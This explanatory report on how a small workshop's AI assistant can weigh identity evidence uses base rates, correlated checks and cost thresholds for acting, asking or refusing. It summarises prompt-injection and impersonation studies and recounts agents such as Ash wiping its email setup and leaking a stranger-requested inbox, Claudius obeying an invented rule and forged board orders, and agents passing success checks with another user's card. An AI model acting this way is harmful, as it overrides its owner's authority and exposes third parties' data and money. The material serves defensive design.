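False acceptance is the greater problem, because an impostor can learn how she writes. Everyone she has emailed has samples of her writing, and a language model can imitate them. In Inverse Turing Bench, a persona prompt with only a few style rules was enough to make people pick the AI over a real person as the human most of the time. That experiment tested whether the AI seemed human, not whether it could pass for a particular person. Mitropolsky and colleagues came closer to testing this by letting models question a real copy of their target before imitating it. This took Gemini's imitation of Opus from clearly recognisable as an imitation to almost indistinguishable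 from the original, but it made some other imitations worse.

A style check would be most valuable against a thief who has taken over someone's mailbox, because the thief's messages pass every check on the address. But the mailbox also gives the thief the best material for imitating the victim, which is years of sent mail. Any error rate for a style check should therefore come from tests in which the impostors had such samples and an AI to help them. Tests with random strangers would produce a much lower error rate but give little indication of how well the check works against the thief.

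Voices have the same weakness. Gausen and colleagues mention scams in which criminals cloned a family member's voice and demanded a ransom. In the speech study, people failed to recognise text-to-speech dialogues as artificial in 36% of cases, although the voices weren't made to imitate anyone the listeners knew. A detector that looks only for artificial speech could catch some clones but would miss a recording of the owner's real voice. When someone at the workshop calls the merchant back on a number from an old invoice, the main evidence that they have reached the merchant is the number, not the familiar voice.

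A matching style or voice can't support a claim to be the principal. Ash, the agent that wiped its own files, accepted an impostor partly because of his tone, and language models tend to treat text that sounds like their user as the user's, whatever channel it came through. The harness should not use style scores when deciding whether to grant access.

A mismatch in style is more useful than a match because it gives the assistant a reason to check. If a message from the owner's account asks for a payment and doesn't sound like her, the assistant can ask her to confirm it through a second channel. The assistant should treat the sender of a message from an unknown account as a stranger, even if the message sounds exactly like her.

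## How often a combined verdict is wrong

When a message from the owner's account doesn't sound like her, the account points to the owner and the style points to an impostor. To weigh the two, the assistant needs to know how often each kind of evidence occurs with the real owner and how often with an impostor. It also needs the base rate, which is how common impostors are overall.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

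If impostors send 1% of the messages that bear the owner's name, the odds of an impostor are 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence compares how probable that evidence is under each explanation:

LR = P(evidence | impostor) / P(evidence | owner).

Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before × LR.

A ratio above 1 makes an impostor more likely, a ratio below 1 makes one less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

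Suppose a check passes 98% of the owner's messages and 2% of the impostors'.

| Result of the check | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an impostor | Probability of an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | | 1/99 | 1% |
| Pass | 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| Fail | 0.98/0.02 = 49 | 0.49 | 33% |

Counting messages gives the same answer. Of 10,000 messages, 9,900 come from the owner and 100 from impostors. The check fails 198 of the owner's messages and 98 of the impostors', so about two-thirds of the messages that fail are the owner's. A pass is much more reliable, because only 2 of the 9,704 messages that pass come from impostors.

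Suppose 5% of the visitors to the workshop's web form are bots, and a weaker detector correctly identifies 77% of bots and 77% of people, which is about how accurate GPTZero was on single conversations. Of 10,000 visitors, the detector flags 385 of the 500 bots and 2,185 of the 9,500 people, so only 15% of those it flags are bots. Labelling every visitor a person would be right 95% of the time but would catch no bots.

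If half of the visitors were bots, 77% of the flags would be right. A flagged visitor is more likely to be a bot than a person only if bots make up more than 23% of visitors. The workshop therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be right from the detector's accuracy alone.

### Rare attacks in real data

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every break-in, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean that only about 2% of alarms were real. For two-thirds to be real, the rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a system that was usually wrong.

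His figures were assumptions, but the result holds for anything rare. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes the same point about users instead of log records. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019), in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*, tested a commercial filter for emails in which an outsider poses as a company employee. They found 4,221 such attacks among 200 million emails. The filter's first stage, which examines the sender's name and address, caught every attack they knew of and wrongly flagged only 0.016% of other emails. But that was still about 32,000 emails, so only 11.7% of its flags were right.

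Stolen logins can be rarer still. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, analysed a year of logins at Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company. Its security team detected 87 account takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins, or about one in 144,000. The researchers tested a check that compares each login's network address and browser with the user's history. At one setting, it caught 68 of the 87 takeovers and asked a typical user with twelve earlier logins for more proof about one time in six. If that rate applied to everyone, it would ask for proof about two million times, and only about one in 30,000 of those requests would go to a thief.

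### What a missing signal is worth

Suppose 30% of honest agents sign their requests and 2% of dishonest ones do. A signature is then 15 times as likely from an honest agent. A missing signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, so it slightly reduces the odds that the agent is honest. If nine agents in ten are honest, the two results change the probability of honesty as follows:

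| Share of honest agents that sign | With a signature | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.3% | 86.5% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 31% |

The second row shows what would happen if almost all honest agents signed and the dishonest ones didn't change. A missing signature would then be strong evidence that an agent is dishonest. If a harness deducts a fixed penalty for a missing signature, that penalty will become too small as adoption grows, so the operator should update the figures from time to time.

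A missing signal can be strong evidence when the party has a record of sending it. If a timber merchant's emails have carried a valid DKIM signature for six years, an unsigned one deserves a closer look, even though many small firms never sign theirs.

A check that could not finish needs its own pair of rates. If server outages affect honest and dishonest senders equally often, the result "unverified" has a ratio of 1 and the harness should leave the odds unchanged. But a dishonest sender can deliberately give a key address that never responds. If dishonest senders produce this result more often, the result counts against the sender.

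### Signals that fail together

With two pieces of evidence, the full rule is

odds after = odds before × P(E₁ | impostor)/P(E₁ | genuine) × P(E₂ | E₁, impostor)/P(E₂ | E₁, genuine).

The last ratio compares how likely the second result is for impostors and for genuine senders, given the first result. The second check's ordinary likelihood ratio can replace it only if, within each group, one result gives no information about the other.

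Suppose the harness runs four checks on an email apparently from the merchant: the domain, the exact address, the thread history and the writing style. Each check passes 98% of genuine emails and 2% of impostors' emails. If the chance of an impostor is 1% before the checks and the email passes all four, multiplying the four likelihood ratios lowers that chance to about one in 570 million.

Now suppose the same 2% of impostors pass every time because they have stolen the merchant's mailbox. Each check still has a false acceptance rate of 2% when tested alone. But an impostor who passes the first check will also pass the other three, so the true chance is about one in 4,600, no better than after the first check. The multiplied figure is too small by a factor of more than 100,000.

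Attackers who hijack real accounts pass many checks at once. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examines 180 incidents in which attackers sent phishing emails from hijacked work accounts. The researchers used a passed SPF or DKIM check as one sign that an email had come from a hijacked account. The hour of sending rarely exposed the attackers either. They wrote within the owner's usual hours in 147 incidents, outside them in 18, and from an account that had been silent for a month in 15. Of the 107 attackers who received a reply, 27 wrote back to reassure the recipient, with messages such as "Yes I sent it to you".

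Writing style might have exposed many of these attackers, since only 7% of the incidents used content tailored to the recipient or organisation. But the emails date from 2018, and a thief can now ask a language model to imitate the mailbox's owner. Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier system that profiled each employee's timing, message data and writing style. It wrongly flagged 1% to 10% of genuine emails, a rate they consider unworkable when attacks are so rare.

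Combining evidence works much better when the signals have different causes. The filter that Cidon and colleagues tested has a second stage that checks the body of emails flagged by the first stage for suspicious requests or links. Adding this stage raised the share of flags that were right from 11.7% to 98.2%, and the filter still caught 96.9% of the known attacks. Most of the first stage's false flags came from employees using personal or university addresses, and few of those emails also contained a suspicious request. The remaining errors included former employees writing from personal addresses to ask for their tax forms, where leaving the company had caused both the unfamiliar address and the unusual request.

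An operator with enough data can learn how much weight each signal deserves. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, tested this on logins at LinkedIn, using the network address and the browser's description of itself. They assumed that the two were independent, while acknowledging that they are not: a phone's browser, for example, is more likely to appear on a phone company's network. With the threshold set to challenge 10% of genuine logins, the results were:

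| Evidence | Account takeovers detected |
|---|---|
| Network address | 44% |
| Browser description | 47% |
| Both, with equal weight | 75% |
| Both, with learned weights | 89% |

Learning the weights requires confirmed examples of attacks, which a furniture workshop won't have in any number. It can instead group its evidence by what a thief would need to steal, and count each group once:

| What the thief has | What can pass together |
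|---|---|
| The merchant's mailbox | Domain check, address match, thread history, sending hours, perhaps style |
| The owner's unlocked phone | Her chat account and any confirmation sent to that phone |
| An agent's private key | Every signature and credential that depends on that key |

Calling the merchant on a number from an old invoice adds evidence even after all the email checks have passed, because the call doesn't depend on his mailbox.

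### Error rates against someone who chooses what to fake

A false acceptance rate of 2% means that the check accepted 2% of the impostors in the test. An impostor who knows what the check looks for can supply it, and their chance of passing may be close to 100%.

Freeman and colleagues tested their best model against several kinds of attacker, all of whom had the right password. They again set it to challenge 10% of genuine logins.

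| Attacker | Detected |
|---|---|
| Uses a simple script from rented servers | 100% |
| Varies network addresses and browsers at random | 99% |
| Uses an address in the victim's country | 99% |
| Also copies the victim's exact browser description | 74% |
| A real attack by a network of hijacked computers | 95% |
| Real compromised accounts | 77% |

The first four rows are from simulations. Detection of the most careful attacker also depended on LinkedIn's records of which addresses and browsers had been involved in abuse, and fell from 74% to 19% without them.

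A single detection rate averages over these attackers, and the unskilled ones usually dominate the average. At Telenor, 97% of the attacks that Wiefling and colleagues identified came from outside the victim's country. A check that flagged only foreign logins would therefore catch 97% of those attacks but miss every thief who used an address in the victim's country.

In LinkedIn's data, a login from a country new to the user was much stronger evidence of one kind of attack than of another. Only 3.7% of legitimate logins came from a new country, compared with 99% of logins in the real network attack and 6.7% of those to compromised accounts. A new country therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 27 for the first kind of attack and less than 2 for the second. Part of the gap arises because the compromised accounts were ones whose attackers had already got past LinkedIn's defences, which included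 a country check.

Attacks on language models show the same gap. Most models resisted a planted command, but after Ye and colleagues adapted it, it succeeded against every model 56% to 70% of the time.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing, 35 attempts give him a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once. If he can run a copy of the check himself, he can discard the failures privately and send only an attempt that passes. The harness should therefore count failed attempts against an account or address, though an attacker who keeps changing addresses will escape that count.

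An impostor also chooses what to request, so the base rate depends on the request. He has little reason to impersonate the merchant to ask about opening hours. Suppose impostors send 1% of all messages in the merchant's name but 20% of those that announce a new bank account. If a message announcing a new account passes the check from the first example, the chance that it came from an impostor is 0.5% instead of 0.02%, and if it fails, the chance is 92%. An operator should estimate base rates separately for risky requests and use false acceptance rates from tests in which the attackers knew about the check.

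### Five classes in one table

So far each case has had two possible answers. Axelsson noted that real intrusion detection has to distinguish many types of event, and an agent likewise has to choose among five classes. A table of true class against assigned class shows every way the agent can confuse them.

The table below uses invented counts for 10,000 messages and passages that the workshop's assistant might handle. Each item needs exactly one true class, so "bot" here means software with no connection to the principal or a known contact, and "stranger" means an unknown person.

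| True class | Assigned: principal | Assigned: known contact | Assigned: stranger | Assigned: bot | Assigned: anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 980 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Known contact | 0 | 1,940 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Stranger | 2 | 18 | 1,330 | 150 | 0 |
| Bot | 0 | 5 | 115 | 380 | 0 |
| Anonymous content | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,988 |

The assistant classifies 9,618 items correctly, an accuracy of 96.2%. In most of its 382 errors it confuses strangers with bots, which hardly matters when someone asks the price of a table. The dangerous errors are in the first column, where it mistook two strangers and twelve passages of anonymous text for its owner.

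Suppose an update corrects 200 of the confusions between strangers and bots but raises those 14 errors to 28. Accuracy rises to 98.0%, so anyone comparing the two versions by accuracy would choose the update, even though it is worse because the assistant now mistakes outsiders' instructions for its owner's twice as often.

Scores for completed tasks can hide the same kind of error. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents whose memory contained a valid login token that belonged to someone other than the user making the request. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official success check while using the wrong person's token. One agent bought the requested earbuds with the other user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

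Each row gives the error rates for one kind of counterparty; for example, the assistant took 2% of the principal's messages for a stranger's. The columns show how far to trust each verdict. Of the 994 items labelled "principal", 14 (1.4%) came from someone else. Another business with similar visitors and attackers could use the same row rates, but it would have to recalculate the columns from its own mix of messages.

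### The data an operator needs

To fill in the table, an operator has to log the result of each check as well as the final verdict, so that it can see which checks fail together. The operator also needs to find the true class of a random sample of items by some means other than the checks, such as asking the owner whether she sent a message. The sample must include items that passed, because an operator that investigates only failures will never find the impostors it accepted.

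Even a good sample will contain few successful impostors. In the first example, only 2 of 9,704 passed messages were false, so a random sample of 500 would probably include neither. User reports help, but they are incomplete. Cidon and colleagues counted 60 attacks caught and 5 missed at five organisations that had reported missed attacks, in the month of the report. Selecting organisations with known misses makes the filter look worse than average, but the count also leaves out any missed attacks that nobody noticed, which has the opposite effect.

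For the rare cells, the operator has to stage attacks, including some by testers with access to a real mailbox and its sent mail. Small tests leave the error rate very uncertain. In *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI imitations of particular people, interrogators picked the real author over an AI impersonator in 13 of 20 rounds (65%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing. If none of *n* independent staged attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the same level of confidence. Showing that it is below 2% therefore takes about 150 attacks with no successes, and the result applies only to the kind of attacker the testers imitated.

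Tests should also include legitimate requests, or an agent that refuses everything will get a perfect score. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents respect permissions, pairs a legitimate and an illegitimate version of each scenario, so it can measure both false acceptances and false refusals. The two versions differ in a detail such as the caller's permissions or the label used to confirm a document's source. Each group of scenarios has only 45 pairs, so an agent with no false acceptances in a group could still have a true false-acceptance rate of nearly 7%. *SudoBench* also rewrote or discarded pairs in which the right answer was debatable, so real cases will often be harder.

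A brief literature search found no published study that fills in the table for all five classes. Existing studies cover individual cells. Lyu and colleagues tested whether agents accept strangers as known customers, and Ye and colleagues tested whether models mistake web text for the user's. Choudhary and colleagues tested how often detectors confuse people with software, and Wiefling and colleagues measured how often a service challenges its genuine users. Shapira and colleagues documented one case of a stranger being taken for the principal, the renamed tester who fooled Ash, but a single case doesn't give a rate. An operator can't combine these results into one table because each study used a different system and different attackers.

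## What each mistake costs, and when to act, ask or refuse

To decide what to do with a doubtful message, the assistant has to weigh how much harm each mistake would do as well as how likely it is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of dealing with an impostor hardly matters when someone asks for the workshop's opening hours, but it is far too high for a payment of €100,000.

In most of the large losses described here, thieves deceived people, not AI agents. These losses are still a fair guide to what an agent could lose, because an agent with access to the same bank account could send the same payment.

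### Trusting the wrong party

Mistaking an impostor for the principal most closely resembles an account takeover, in which a bank carries out a thief's orders as if they came from its customer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, records about 4,700 such complaints for 2025. Losses totaled $359.7 million, or about $77,000 per complaint.

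In business email compromise, a thief poses as someone whose payment requests the victim normally follows, such as a manager, lawyer or supplier. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. The typical loss is probably much smaller, because a few very large thefts can raise the average. The total also combines losses from two mistakes that an agent could make too. An employee who obeys a fake manager has mistaken an impostor for the principal, while one who pays a fake supplier has mistaken a stranger for a known contact.

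Trusting a false lawyer is a common example of the second mistake. In August 2025, people buying a home wired more than $449,000 to a thief after receiving an email that appeared to come from their attorneys. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a loss of nearly €100 million at a bank whose chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. According to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, US prosecutors announced charges in November 2026 against three people accused of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. The indictment, not yet tested in court, alleges that they targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half.

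The cost of taking anonymous content for an instruction is harder to establish. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent settles invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text giving new bank details, and the agent pays him. The commentary also has a real example of fraudulent pages misleading an AI. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website, fraudsters set up copies of it, and ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers. The commentary gives no figure for the losses.

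Mistaking a bot for a person usually costs little each time. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) lists what bots do on sites meant for people, such as creating accounts, posting fake reviews and using up scarce resources, but the cost of each would depend on the site. If the workshop gives a bot a €10 discount, it loses €10, but one program can open three hundred accounts and cost it €3,000.

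### Shop agents deceived about who was in charge

Two trials tested agents that ran real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to the company's staff. Anthropic added a second agent as Claudius's "CEO" and let staff vote on the new agent's name. One employee told Claudius that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested, and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the votes without evidence and announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. The people running the project had to restore the CEO agent. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase.

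The *Wall Street Journal* then ran its own version, with nearly 70 journalists as customers. According to the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished, one of them told Claudius that charging customers broke a company rule. The rule was made up, but Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved purchases that the staff gave away, including a live fish and bottles of wine. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

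Here too, Anthropic added a CEO agent, which ended the free offers. A reporter then presented forged documents in which "the board" suspended the CEO's powers and, as Futurism describes, all sales for profit. Both agents accepted them. The loss of more than $1,000 can't be attributed to any one trick, and because the journalists were trying to break the shop, it doesn't show what ordinary customers would do. But the invented rule worked even though the journalist didn't give a false name. Claudius needed to check whether he had authority over prices, and knowing who he was would not have answered that.

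### Turning away a genuine party

Figures for false rejections usually measure how often they happen, not how much harm they do. At Telenor, under one setting of the login check, a typical user would have had to give more proof about one time in six. That takes a few seconds for a user who has her phone, but a user who has lost hers could be locked out. The one-in-six rate doesn't show how many users would have been locked out.

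Ignoring a genuine party can be as expensive as trusting a false one. After the home buyers sent $449,000 to the thief, their attorneys tried without success to contact the bank that had received it. The FBI's team for recovering stolen money then asked the bank to freeze the account, and the full amount was still there. The FBI gives no reason for the bank's silence, but a bank has to be careful with strangers who want to block a customer's money. If the thief had moved faster, the buyers could have lost all of it because of the delay.

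Detectors also flag real people. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) tested a set of bot-detection rules on 2,206 web requests from university students. The rules wrongly flagged about 70 of the requests, or 3.16%. The researchers think the students who sent them were probably experimenting with tools that make one browser look like another. The rate is a share of requests, not of people, and it could be higher or lower for the workshop's customers.

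A CAPTCHA takes time even when a person passes it. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of Google's reCAPTCHA, cites a report of more than 100 million daily users by 2010 and describes "an immense human cost". At ten seconds each per day, those users would have spent about 280,000 hours a day on it. The people who give up are harder to count. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* says its results apply only to users willing to solve the tests, so they exclude customers who leave for another shop.

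A shop that turns away honest agents loses whatever they would have spent. RUSI reports that, according to the department store John Lewis, AI agents now make 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. Not every search leads to a sale, though, and Loosemore (2026) notes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers, that visits to US shops from AI services in July 2025 were less likely than other visits to end in a purchase. Most of those visitors were people following a link, so the comparison is only a rough guide to agents that buy.

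A refusal doesn't always protect the principal. One agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues became suspicious of a researcher and refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave him the owner's private email address during the exchange.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a message bears the owner's name and the assistant can only act or refuse. Let *q* be the probability that an impostor sent it, *A* the loss from accepting an impostor, and *R* the loss from refusing the real owner. A correct decision costs nothing. Then

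expected loss from acting = *qA*, and

expected loss from refusing = (1 − *q*)*R*.

Acting is better when *qA* < (1 − *q*)*R*. Moving the terms with *q* to one side gives *q*(*A* + *R*) < *R*, so the assistant should act only if

*q* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If accepting an impostor and refusing the owner are equally harmful, the agent should refuse when the chance that it is dealing with an impostor is above 50%. If accepting an impostor is 99 times as harmful as refusing the owner, that threshold falls to 1%.

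This rule comes from cost-sensitive classification, the part of machine learning that weighs errors by how serious they are instead of only counting them. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives a standard account of it.

The same rule works for the other classes, with their own values of *A* and *R*. Suppose the workshop loses €10 when it gives a bot the discount and €100 when it drives away a real customer. It should refuse only visitors who are more than 91% likely to be bots. In the earlier example, where 5% of visitors were bots, only 15% of the visitors the detector flagged were bots. Serving a flagged visitor would cost the workshop €1.50 on average, and refusing one would cost €85.

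### Asking first

C. K. Chow added a third choice in his 1957 and 1970 papers on character recognition. A machine that is unsure of a letter can leave the decision to a person. Researchers call this the reject option, which is a confusing name here because for an agent it means asking rather than refusing.

Suppose asking the owner a question causes a loss of *C* in time and annoyance, she always answers, and the question always stops an impostor. The loss from asking is then *C* whoever sent the message, so asking is better than acting when *C* < *qA*, and better than refusing when *C* < (1 − *q*)*R*.

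Suppose a message that has passed a check has a 0.02% chance of being false, *R* is €5 and *C* is €1. The three requests below differ only in how much an impostor could cost the workshop.

| Request | *A* | Expected loss from acting | From refusing | From asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the calendar | €100 | €0.02 | €5 | €1 | Act |
| Delete a file | €10,000 | €2 | €5 | €1 | Ask |
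| Make a payment | €100,000 | €21 | €5 | €1 | Ask |

If the assistant can't reach the owner, it should delete the file, since €2 is less than €5, but it should not make the payment.

The last answer holds only if refusing costs little. If the merchant will sell the oak to someone else tonight and the workshop would lose €500, refusing costs far more than the €21 expected loss from paying. Thieves know this, which is why so many of their messages are urgent. The assistant should therefore estimate *R* from the workshop's own records, such as the due date on the order, not from the message.

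A refusal also does less harm if it tells the other party what to do next. Loosemore recommends that a service refuse politely and give its reason. A merchant who learns that his invoice failed a check can call the workshop, but if his message disappears, he may not know that anything is wrong.

### Questions that an impostor can answer

The assumption that asking always exposes an impostor is generous. Let *s* be the share of impostors who get past the question, and *m* the share of genuine requests that it blocks, for example because the owner doesn't reply. Then

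expected loss from asking = *C* + *qsA* + (1 − *q*)*mR*.

When *m* is zero, asking about the payment is still better than refusing only if the question exposes at least 81% of impostors. Asking about the file deletion is better than acting even if the question exposes just under half of them, so a question too weak for the payment can be good enough for the deletion.

These shares apply to impostors who have already passed the first check, and many of those will have stolen the owner's account. Sending a question to the same account exposes almost none of them, so asking adds a step but leaves nearly all of the risk.

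Ash, one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested, made a simple version of this mistake. A researcher who wasn't its owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it offered to reset the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her a second time, but Ash never asked the mailbox's owner to confirm. It then wiped its email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

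An approver who nearly always says yes is not much better. In Project Vend, Claudius had to ask the CEO agent for permission to treat customers leniently. The CEO refused more than a hundred requests but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. The requests were for favours and did not test whether the CEO could detect impostors. But if an approver allowed eight-ninths of all payment requests, false and genuine alike, asking it about the €100,000 payment would have an expected loss of about €20, almost as much as paying without asking.

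Asking works when the answer comes from a source that a thief doesn't control. In April 2025, a thief tricked a city government office in Oregon into sending more than $6 million. The FBI had already asked the receiving bank to freeze money in the same account after another fraud a month earlier. The receiving bank contacted the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions. The instructions were false, and the sending bank recalled the money.

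### What the sums leave out

In an expected-loss calculation, a 0.02% chance of losing €100,000 counts the same as a certain loss of €21. That is reasonable for a large company that makes thousands of such decisions, but one theft of that size could close a small workshop. The owner can allow for this by setting *A* well above the payment amount, or by requiring the agent to ask about every payment above a fixed sum.

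The fact that banks sometimes recover stolen money does not justify reducing *A*. The FBI's recovery team froze 58% of the money in the 3,900 cases it took up in 2025, but those cases had been reported in time for the team to act. All the money it froze that year, from every type of fraud, came to less than a quarter of the losses reported from business email compromise alone. If the agent discloses a secret, the disclosure cannot be reversed at all.

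The sums also treat each message separately. At a 0.02% chance of an impostor and €1 per question, the assistant would make any payment below about €4,850 without asking. A thief who had passed the check could therefore take €96,000 by requesting twenty payments of €4,800. The FBI describes account takeovers with 50 or more transfers to different accounts at the same time. The harness should set *A* to the total an account has requested over a day or a week, not just the latest request. Repeated requests can also persuade the model. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, one reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it made everything free for a day.

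Frequent questions make the answers less reliable. If the assistant asks about every payment and only one request in about 4,850 is false, the owner will say yes thousands of times before she sees a false one. By then she may be approving without reading, which would raise *s* from near zero to near one. None of the trials described here measured how quickly that happens. The workshop can let the assistant make routine payments to known accounts without asking. It can also have the assistant include the name, the amount and any change of bank account in each question, so that a false request looks different from the usual ones.

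Some of the loss falls on people outside the workshop. A researcher with no authority over Ash said time was running out and asked it for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him the sender and subject of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give the same researcher the social security number in an email, but forwarded him the whole email, including the number and bank and medical details. Jarvis also disclosed an email containing a personal secret of a third person, who had no say in how Jarvis's owner set up the agent.

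The law may also leave unclear who has to pay. In RUSI's example of the hidden text, a UK bank could argue that the business had authorised the payment by giving its agent the power to settle invoices. A separate scheme reimburses small businesses that a fraudster tricks into sending money, but its rules don't make clear whether it applies when he tricks only their software. Rijo reports Cloudflare's argument that websites bear the cost of disputes over purchases by customers' agents. An operator that counts only its own losses will set *A* too low and let its agent take risks at other people's expense.

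### The case for limiting actions

Some people think operators pay too much attention to identity. In *Intent, Not Identity* (O'Reilly, October 2026), Reyzelman argues that the identity systems now being built for AI agents will show who is asking for access but not whether to grant it.

Loosemore makes a similar argument for businesses and public services. A service can't count on noticing an agent that works inside the customer's own login, and an attacker may have taken control of an agent that does identify itself. He therefore wants safeguards on the action itself, whether or not the service can tell who is asking: a cap on spending, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result.

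His view fits the arithmetic. The expected loss from acting is *q* times *A*. Better identification lowers *q* and limits lower *A*, so cutting either by a factor of ten reduces the expected loss equally. But the workshop can set *A* itself, in program code that no message can override, whereas it can only estimate *q*, and a thief with a stolen account can make that estimate badly wrong. TrustFork found that proving the agents' names were genuine did not make its orchestrator's decisions safer, which is another reason for caution about identity.

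Limits fail if they leave out an action that can lose money. In the newspaper's trial, Claudius could spend up to $80 on a single purchase. Thirteen purchases at that limit would have used up its $1,000, and the limit did not stop it from cutting its prices to zero. Project Vend had a stricter rule on purchases, but no rule prevented Claudius from announcing a new chief executive. The workshop would need limits on its prices, refunds and public statements as well as its payments.

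### Why the limits still depend on the party

One set of limits for everyone would have to be strict enough for a stranger, so the owner could no longer tell her assistant to pay for the oak. If the limits were loose enough for her, anyone who found the web form could order a payment.

Most of Loosemore's controls also rely on identity. A fresh confirmation is useful only if the service knows who the customer is and how to reach her. The receipt has to go to her, not the thief, and only she should be able to undo an order. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a general freedom to choose whom to pay. The narrower permission limits an action, but the harness can't enforce it without knowing which suppliers and accounts are genuine.

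A list of permitted actions will also miss some reasonable requests. The blog Unmitigated Risk compares an AI agent to a consultant whose badge reads "CEO's Proxy". When she needs to enter the basement, the guard lets her in, although nobody had listed the basement in advance. The building's own policy still limits where she can go, but the badge shows the guard whose authority she carries.

For the workshop, limits that depend on the party might look like this:

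| Who is asking | What the assistant does alone | What needs the owner's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's account | Summarises the calendar; pays recorded accounts up to a daily total | New bank accounts, larger payments, deletions |
| The timber merchant | Confirms delivery dates | New bank details, changes to an order |
| A stranger or unknown bot | Quotes prices; takes a few bookings | Special prices, large orders |
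| A web page or pasted text | Uses it as information | Any action the text calls for |

Loosemore also uses identity, starting with the operator's signature, and his process chart includes the rule "No signature, no entry". That rule conflicts with his warning that many agents will carry no evidence. A service that followed it would turn away honest unsigned agents but still admit agents working undetected in a customer's browser.

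People disagree about whether strong evidence of identity should ever be enough, on its own, for a large or irreversible action. For the €100,000 payment, where asking costs €1, the assistant could skip the question only if the chance of an impostor were below 0.001%. If impostors send 1% of the messages, the check would have to accept fewer than about one impostor in a thousand. Showing that would take about 3,000 staged attacks with no successes. A small business can't run such a test, so its assistant should ask.

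Identity evidence is more useful for smaller requests. Without a check, if there is a 1% chance that a message is from an impostor, the assistant should ask about anything that could cost more than €100. If the message passes the check, that limit rises to about €4,850, which covers most of a workshop's daily business. But if the message announces a new bank account, the chance of an impostor is still 0.5% after it passes, and the limit is only about €200.
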